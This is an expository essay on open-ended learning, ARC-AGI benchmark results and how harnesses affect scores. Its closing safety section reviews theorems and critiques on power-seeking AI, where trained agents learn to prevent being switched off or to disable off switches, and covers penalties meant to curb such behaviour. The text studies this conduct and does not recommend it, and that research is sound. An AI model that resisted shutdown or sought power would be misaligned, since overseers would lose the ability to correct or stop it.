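A model can also choose training tasks for other agents. In July 2026, Pantè and colleagues published VIP, a method in which a video-language model analyses recordings of a team of agents and recommends their next training tasks. They tested it on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with the agents controlling one side's troops.

The motivating example is a team that gained a clear advantage in numbers but lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so a method that measures only wins would detect no progress. The video model recommended practising the same battle again, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

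The researchers kept three maps out of training. In the first, ten marines face eleven; in the second, three troops of one type face four of another; in the third, two identical mixed teams of eight fight each other. Zero-shot transfer is unlikely to work in this game, so agents from each training programme trained further on each map before the test. The table shows how often they won, averaged over five runs.

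| Earlier training | 10 against 11 | 3 against 4 | 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random choice of tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Best method based on numerical scores | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| VIP | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The video clearly helped on the second map. On the first map, VIP did about as well as a random choice, and differences of a few points mean little with only five runs. Agents whose training was chosen by numerical scores did worse than agents with no earlier training, so a poorly chosen curriculum can do harm.

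These programmes are open-ended in a much weaker sense than evolution is. Pantè and colleagues call them open-ended because they don't aim at any particular final task, but the video model picked from a fixed list of 12 maps at different difficulty levels, and each programme contained 16 tasks.

### Novel to an observer, yet learnable

With such different systems sharing the label, a definition would be useful. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, which they call *artifacts*. These might be aircraft designs, scientific ideas or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first $t$ artifacts and then tries to predict artifact $T$. The error of that prediction is $\ell(t, T)$. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

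$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

The first condition means that however much the observer has studied, a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead. The second means that studying more of the past always improves predictions. Suppose an engineering student is studying a series of aircraft designs, with these average errors:

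| Designs studied | Error on design 10 | Error on design 20 | Error on design 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise along each row, so the later designs are novel. They fall down each column, so the designs are learnable.

The definition excludes two cases that would score highly on a simple novelty measure. The first is the noisy television. An observer soon learns that the static is random, and from then on no picture is harder to predict than any other. The second is a television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels. It produces novelty, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

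Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues note that a mouse would find the aircraft designs novel but couldn't learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them but find nothing new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. By their account, AdA was open-ended for about a month. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also qualifies, because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from.

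A system can keep producing surprising behaviour in one domain without being ready for unknown tasks. AlphaGo could surprise Go players for as long as it trained, but it would still have been useless at chess. Hughes and colleagues recognise that such a system is narrow, and they propose combining open-ended search with models trained on broad human data.

### How much information a reward requires

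Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. An agent can keep producing novel, learnable policies without getting better at anything. Their definition therefore counts only information that the agent needs to earn more reward.

They work with *bandits*, simple environments in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward $\rho$ is the least information about the environment with which an agent could earn it:

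$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar{r}_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

$\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ is the action, $\bar{r}_\theta(A)$ is its average reward, and $I$ is mutual information. In the three-room example, suppose one room has a reward of 1 and each room is equally likely to be the one. With no information, an agent can average 1/3. It needs at least 0.21 bits to average 0.6, 1.02 bits to average 0.9, and 1.585 bits to average 1, after which more information can't raise its reward.

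By this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time. The three rooms don't meet it, and neither does any environment with a finite number of actions. An environment with infinitely many actions also falls short if their rewards are unrelated to one another, because the bit-equivalent then grows at most with the logarithm of time. It can reach about 10 bits after 1,000 steps and about 20 after a million.

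Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes. It has an endless row of switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward while it is on. The amounts come from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% of the switches increase the reward. Turning on switches at random lowers the reward on average, but an agent that learns which ones help can always improve by investigating a few more. Some standard algorithms fail because they try to turn on infinitely many switches at once, and others because they consider only a fixed number. The researchers give a modified algorithm that succeeds.

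This definition connects open-endedness with getting better, but it assumes that the form of the reward is known and that the designer has a prior over $\theta$. A developer preparing for unknown tasks lacks both. An environment can also be open-ended in this sense without ever presenting a new kind of task. The endless row, for example, contains only switches.

Momennejad and Raileanu offer a third definition, based on what an agent can build from a small set of basic operations and rules for combining them. Ten operations, for example, can form 100,000 sequences of five. They suggest training a system to predict the next operation in a solution, so that it learns reusable parts. This training addresses their criticism of agents that replay whole skills, but it uses an ordinary objective and works only if new tasks need the same parts.

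### Is there still an objective?

Most algorithms in this area optimise something. Novelty search maximises a distance, *Absolute Zero* optimises an explicit formula, and POET trains each agent on an ordinary reward for crossing its course. But they have no target for the final result. For example, nobody running POET decides in advance which course the walker should eventually be able to cross.

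The definitions, by contrast, are tests, not something a system has to maximise. A definition would become an objective if a developer trained a system to pass it. With Hughes and colleagues' definition, the developer would have to choose the observer's measure of error, which determines what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues stress that this measure must be fixed without knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could declare almost anything open-ended. With Zhu and Van Roy's definition, the reward itself comes from outside. Training a system on either definition would therefore bring back a judgement about what matters.

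The *minimal criterion* approach comes closest to doing without an objective. It lets any candidate that passes a threshold reproduce, without ranking those that pass. Hamidi compares this to nature, where grass and grasshoppers persist side by side and it makes no sense to ask which is better.

A threshold makes Goodhart's law less harmful. In the earlier example, training on the proxy $(1, 0.8, 0)$ produced an agent that always went to A, although B was best for the eventual task $(0.6, 1, 0)$. If the developer instead keeps every policy that scores at least 0.7 on the proxy, they keep both "always A" and "always B", so the best policy is still available when the task arrives. But the threshold discards "always C", which would be the best policy if the task turned out to be "reach C".

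Sensorimotor AI reports that David Abel, a critic of the standard assumptions of reinforcement learning, asked Hamidi where such a threshold comes from. Hamidi answered that it ultimately comes from evolution, whose specific mechanisms researchers can study. This is reasonable for animals, which only have to stay alive, but in a simulation the designer decides what an agent needs to survive, how scarce it is and what the agent can do to get it. These decisions constrain the result less than a reward for a particular task would, but they still determine which abilities help an agent survive.

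### Testing the analogy with evolution

The biological argument starts from successes such as the zebra mussel, which are a biased sample because people notice the species that clog their pipes and not those that die in a ballast tank. Invasion ecologists' rule of thumb, the tens rule, is that about one in ten imported species turns up in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. By that rule, about one in 1,000 imported species would become a pest, though real rates vary widely and are often much higher for vertebrates.

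It is also unclear how different the Great Lakes were from the zebra mussel's earlier habitats. The lakes had different predators and competitors, but like those habitats, they had fresh water, food and hard surfaces to cling to. Lehman and colleagues describe the lakes as far outside the mussels' direct evolutionary experience, but do not measure the difference. A fair comparison with machine learning would need the success rate across all introductions and a measure of how much each new habitat differed from the old one.

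Their other main example, people who drive abroad, raises a different problem, because no ancestor was selected for driving. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution produced brains that learn, and that most human abilities come from what those brains learn within a lifetime and pass on through culture. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only 1/10,000 of that learning reached the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

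Pope is arguing against a different claim, that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable in the way humans did, but the point matters here too. A person who copes with British roads is using a general ability to learn, along with years of practice on other roads. This looks more like a well-trained learner generalising than like selection among a population of bets.

Lehman and colleagues could reply that evolution had to find that learner, which is why they want a search space that includes learning algorithms. Some evolved robustness also depends little on learning. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice fear open spaces. These crude rules work even against predators the animals have never seen. Evolution seems to have produced both simple cautious rules and powerful learners, and only the learners have a close counterpart in today's large networks.

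The argument is weakest on computational efficiency. Pope estimates that the brains of one million people make about $10^{15}$ updates in total over one generation, all of which contribute to one small change in the species' genes. He calls this a shockingly inefficient use of computation and argues that, for a given amount of computation, developers do better to train one large model than millions of small ones with slightly different designs.

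*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's standard of evidence, under which a historical case stops counting once people understand its mechanism and find that it doesn't directly apply to AI. The objection has some force, since few analogies would meet that standard, but it doesn't reduce the computation evolution needs. Lehman and colleagues accept that evolution used extreme amounts of computation, and they suggest starting an open-ended process from existing language models so that it needn't evolve intelligence from scratch. Such a process would also inherit the gaps in what those models learned, and nobody yet knows whether variation and filtering would correct them.

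## Tests on unseen tasks and what they show

Although nobody can train a system on tasks that nobody has thought of, a tester can invent new tasks after training and try the system on them. The tester needs only some tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen, not the probabilities $P(T)$ or a complete list of tasks. In the three-room example, the tester could add a fourth door to the hub, put the reward behind it and watch what the agent does.

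A test on unseen tasks works only while the developer doesn't know what the tasks are. If the developer hears about the fourth door and trains the next agent on hubs with four, five and six doors, that agent will probably pass, but its score will be weak evidence of how it would cope with a staircase. Goodhart's law applies to tests of adaptation too, so testers have to keep inventing new kinds of task.

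### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet gave this kind of testing a theoretical basis in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Tasks further from that experience count for more. Skill alone is a poor measure because a developer can increase it with extra practice or built-in knowledge. If two programs play a new board game equally well, but one practised for 50 games and the other for 50 million, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

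Chollet also made a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that language models did badly on the puzzles until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

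The Foundation believes that developers then optimised for this kind of puzzle, deliberately or not. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, even a hidden puzzle will resemble one it has trained on. As evidence, the Foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3. The model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

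### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The games rely only on knowledge the designers consider basic to all people, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide. They use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

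They also have a practical test of novelty. Two games are probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The Foundation published 25 of the easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for a competition. Testing commercial models carries a small risk of leaks because the models run on their developers' computers. The hidden games mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

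Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them completed it. When the Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. For level $l$, the baseline $h_l$ is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try. If the agent completes it in $a_l$ actions, its score for the level is

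$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores 0. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If the agent completes $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The final score is the average over all games. (The printed formula lets a level score up to 1.32, because it squares the ratio after capping it, while the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. In either case, no game can score above 100%.)

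Suppose a game has five levels. An agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 3 and never finishes level 4. Its score is $(1 + 2 + 3 \times 0.25)/15$, or 25%.

These scores depend on how many actions an agent uses as well as how many levels it finishes, so they are not success rates. An agent that finished every level of every game but used 25% more actions than the baseline would score 64%. One that finished only the first level of each five-level game, using three times the baseline's actions, would score 0.7%.

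### From below 1% to 100%

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best result for a leading general-purpose model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. A much smaller system had already scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview contest, which used three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture, much as the UNREAL agent had learned to control pixels. The Foundation describes the system's method as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination.

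OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections and solved five games that no model had solved before.

OpenAI argued that Sol's low score was partly due to the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI described one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's own.

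The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so before each move Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its actions and some short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Sol's score then rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much output. The 13.3% was Sol's score on the easier public games, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with the official 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

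In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two setups. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the provider adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores on the hidden games were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

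Later models showed similar gaps. The next table combines ARC Prize's figures for Astra with scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the Foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
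| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

With only 55 games, the standard error of a score is at most about 7 percentage points. Most of the gaps between the two columns are too large to be chance, but the differences within the last column could be.

In a run with the adapter that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level. This result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that even successful AI systems would need more exploration than people.

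The competition on the other 55 hidden games was harder in that entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. They learned about the test games only through these files and the text in the model's context, with no change to the network's weights.

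### How much a harness should supply

The 99.9% is a legitimate zero-shot score under Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot generalisation, which lets an agent use everything it has observed during its attempt. The adapter supplied memory rather than advice about the games, and the people who set the baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the software, but Astra was the same model in both runs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the Foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.) The standard harness measures something narrower, which includes how well a model decides what to write down for itself.

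Astra's scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even at the lowest reasoning setting. Astra's lower scores in the standard runs therefore seem to have come mostly from a lack of continuity from one move to the next.

Some harnesses supply much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games, and Sol alone scored 95.35%. These scores are impressive for models whose weights hadn't changed, but retries made the test easier. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it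 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of particular games. In the Foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had worked with only a few of the public games. If a designer has already worked out what a player needs to do, a high score partly measures the designer's adaptation to the game.

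### Does broad training suffice?

Astra's result is strong evidence that large models with broad training can handle tasks nobody has described to them. Astra worked out what each game was about in fewer moves than most of the human players who succeeded. Nobody maintained a population of policies or trained an explicit diversity measure during the test.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from scale. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra for outsiders to separate the effects of its size, its data and its training tasks. Small systems can also do surprisingly well. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. A year earlier, the winning score on the private leaderboard was 24%. Frieder's system used a model with 176 billion parameters, and he credits its results to many complementary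 choices in how it was designed, trained and run, rather than to any single one.

The larger uncertainty is what the models were trained on. The Foundation warned in April that developers could raise their scores by training on large numbers of artificial games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The format had been public for more than five months when Astra appeared. If OpenAI trained Astra on such games, the hidden games were new tasks of a known kind, and the result is less informative about tasks that nobody foresaw. Because the hidden games had unfamiliar rules, such training is less likely to explain the whole result, but it still could.

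Between Sol and Astra, the official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much smaller rise on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from 65.7% to 72.6%. This difference could come from training aimed at games, or from a general improvement that carried Astra past the threshold for understanding them. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

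Counting actions also leaves out part of Chollet's definition. Human participants had no practice on ARC-AGI-3, whereas a model may have played many similar games in training, and the score does not account for this difference. The score also excludes the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human participants received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra learned from fewer moves, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its skill-acquisition efficiency as Chollet fully defines it.

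### Are anticipated tasks poor preparation?

Lehman and colleagues took the opposite view, that systems trained on anticipated tasks remain fragile on new ones, and used an earlier ARC test as an example. Results from 2026 support them. Being good at ARC-AGI-2, which has puzzles with worked examples, evidently didn't prepare two models for ARC-AGI-3, which has games without instructions. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, still showed a similar gap, scoring 81.7% and 2.55%.

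The support is weaker than it looks, because Sol's harness also kept deleting its reasoning. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. So whatever made earlier models fragile on this kind of task was not a permanent limit of systems trained in advance by their developers.

A low score on a new test also depends partly on how its designers chose the tasks. The Foundation aims each version at what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and people, so its designers look for tasks that current models can't do. If they succeed, the first scores will be low even if the models can do most other new tasks. Estimating how often models fail on new tasks in general would require choosing tasks without first checking which ones are difficult for the models.

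Each new ARC-AGI test has stayed hard for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted a little over one, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Models may have become better at adapting, developers may have become quicker at preparing for a new kind of test, or both.

### Many training environments or few?

If broad training works, developers still need to know how carefully to choose the environments. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes two hypotheses. The *easy paths* hypothesis is that many environments would lead a sufficiently powerful learner to general intelligence. The *hard paths* hypothesis is that few would, and that most learners would get stuck with narrow skills.

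An environment may reward general intelligence and still fail to produce it. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to improve its score. If every step towards a chess-specific trick improves the score, while the first steps towards general reasoning don't, training will favour the trick. Ngo therefore asks how much better a general intelligence would do in an environment and how easily small improvements would lead to general intelligence.

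Ngo leans towards taking hard paths seriously. One reason is that people once regarded chess, Go and StarCraft as marks of intelligence, but training on them produced systems that were good only at those games. Another is that there is no direct way to reward performance on unseen tasks.

Ngo argues that human evolution doesn't show that the right environment is easy to find, even though nobody designed ours. Only generally intelligent beings can ask how rare such environments are, so they will always find that their own was good enough, whatever the answer. He suggests imagining that other animals had as many neurons as humans, without any added weight or energy use, and evolved for another hundred million years. He expects most species would develop new skills suited to their way of life but would never do advanced mathematics, perhaps because they are too solitary or can't handle complex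 tools.

A commenter on the post replied that environments were not holding researchers back. Nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator, agents did not struggle with Atari because there were too few games, and GPT-3's training had not covered all the available text even once. Ngo conceded that his claim was weaker for the present than for the coming decades, but he asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on. He also agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the choice of environment mattered less than he had thought.

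Later language models strengthened that evidence, because they gained a broad base of abilities from predicting ordinary text, which nobody wrote as a training environment. But the Foundation's account of today's reasoning models suggests that the later stages of training are closer to Ngo's bottleneck. It reports that these models can automate work when they have enough background knowledge and a program can check the answers exactly, and that building those checks is expensive. People therefore still have a large role in deciding which tasks to make trainable.

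Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* argues that better reinforcement learning environments are unlikely to speed up progress beyond its existing trend. ARC-AGI-3 scores did jump within months, but one test can't establish whether the overall trend has changed, especially when its designers chose tasks that models couldn't yet do. To distinguish between Ngo's hypotheses, researchers would need to train similar models on different sets of environments and compare them on tasks unlike any in those sets. The leading developers have not published such a comparison for the models that did best in 2026.

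### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and they are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing in a game changes while the player thinks, and players can restart a level, so a mistake only uses up actions. A driver new to British roads can't stop the traffic to think or restart the journey after a crash, and other drivers won't always react in the same way.

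The goals are also closed-ended. A player has to discover what counts as winning, but each level already has an answer. In contrast, someone who asks for a better way to run a hospital may not know what a good answer would look like, and two doctors may disagree about whether a proposed answer is good. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

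GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, but OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the more practical skill of using a computer. Adapting quickly to an unfamiliar game is evidently not enough to make a model reliable at computer work. But using a computer differs from playing these games in many ways, so the lower score doesn't show that the model still has trouble with novelty.

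## What training for readiness means for safety

Developers want systems that can handle tasks nobody foresaw, but this readiness can also make a system harder to control. The average score an agent could reach over many possible tasks measures how useful its position is. This average is also close to what people mean by power, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has.

### Power as an average over goals

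Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[V_r^*(s) - r(s)\right]$$

Here $V_r^*(s)$ is the highest value an agent can get from $s$ onwards with reward function $r$, and the average is over an assumed distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $r(s)$, the reward in the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

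In the three-room example with standard normal rewards, the hub's power is 0.846, the average reward of the best room across tasks. If someone locks the agent in room A, its power falls to 0, because it can get only A's reward, which averages 0 across tasks.

Power differs from readiness because the formula assumes the agent will act perfectly from now on. The hub's power is therefore 0.846 even for an untrained agent that would often pick the wrong door. But readiness does depend on power when an agent has to wait for its task. Suppose somebody will announce the rewards one step from now. An agent that stays in the hub can earn 0.846 per step on average, while one that has already entered a room can expect 0. Training for a high average score would therefore teach the agent to wait in the hub. If people sometimes switched off waiting agents during training, and the agents could prevent it,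 they would learn to prevent it too. If the developer always announced the task at the start, the agent would not have this reason to learn either behavior.

Turner and colleagues also prove results that hold for many distributions at once. Suppose the hub has a switch that turns the agent off permanently, and the off state has its own reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to A, B, C and the off state in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a room does in the other 18, so most assignments make it optimal to leave the switch alone. The general theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make it optimal to avoid a given final state as make it optimal to end up there.

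Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### What the theorems leave open

The counting argument applies to room A as well, which is best in only 6 of the 24 assignments. The argument therefore depends on the number of alternatives, not on anything special about being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this in a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the switch in the hub led to nine such states, the best of the twelve rewards would lie behind the switch in three quarters of all assignments, so by the same reasoning most agents would press it.

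Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept the conclusion, in which case developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly, but then we can predict little about what agents will do by counting states.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave with its actual values. An agent that assigns a value of 3 to being off and at most 2 to everything else will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would make it do something else. Agents also don't pursue everything that would help them. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and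 the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewards shape a network's computations during training, but that the network need not end up with reward as its goal. A distribution over reward functions is therefore not a distribution over the goals of trained systems.

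*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. Its result requires only that changing some setting can redirect the agent's choice. In one toy example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The result doesn't cover an agent that picks A whatever the setting.

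Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is the result most relevant to zero-shot adaptation, where several rules often fit the training rewards, such as "go where the number is highest" and "always go to A". But it still assumes that the agent has a goal in the sense the proof requires.

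Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between these views. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is therefore often of little use for prediction. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people have most reason to worry about.

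The theorems give developers a reason to check whether an agent resists shutdown, particularly if its training rewarded it for keeping its options open. Developers can't use them to estimate how likely such resistance is, because that depends on what training produces.

### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

The value an agent could get on other tasks can also serve as a safeguard. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the problem that designers make mistakes in reward functions and often notice them only afterwards. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, correcting its reward function won't repair it. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected task will be, but a broken machine makes many tasks harder, probably including that one.

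Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ alongside its main task. It then penalises each action for changing how well the agent could do on them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the main task, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could get on auxiliary task $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that task. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

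Suppose there are three auxiliary tasks, each worth 9 if the agent does nothing. Smashing through a door would leave them worth 9, 0 and 0, a total change of 18 out of 27. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty is $0.67 \times 18/27 \approx 0.45$. Opening the door normally might leave them worth 9, 8 and 8, for a penalty of only 0.05. The agent will open the door normally unless smashing it brings at least 0.40 more reward.

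Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In four, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect: pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and the mistake to avoid was putting the vase back on the belt afterwards. The table shows which versions of the agent got the best possible outcome.

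| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop anything that moves, including the pallet. If it instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back. The full method avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

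Penalising gains in ability as well as losses discourages an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be switched off has almost no ability left if it does nothing, so disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could do. A penalty on losses alone would not count this increase.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary task gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now has a value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it has a value of 249, a difference of only 1. The penalty becomes large only if the agent compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown. A version that learned without a model of the environment couldn't make this comparison, and it failed the off-switch test.

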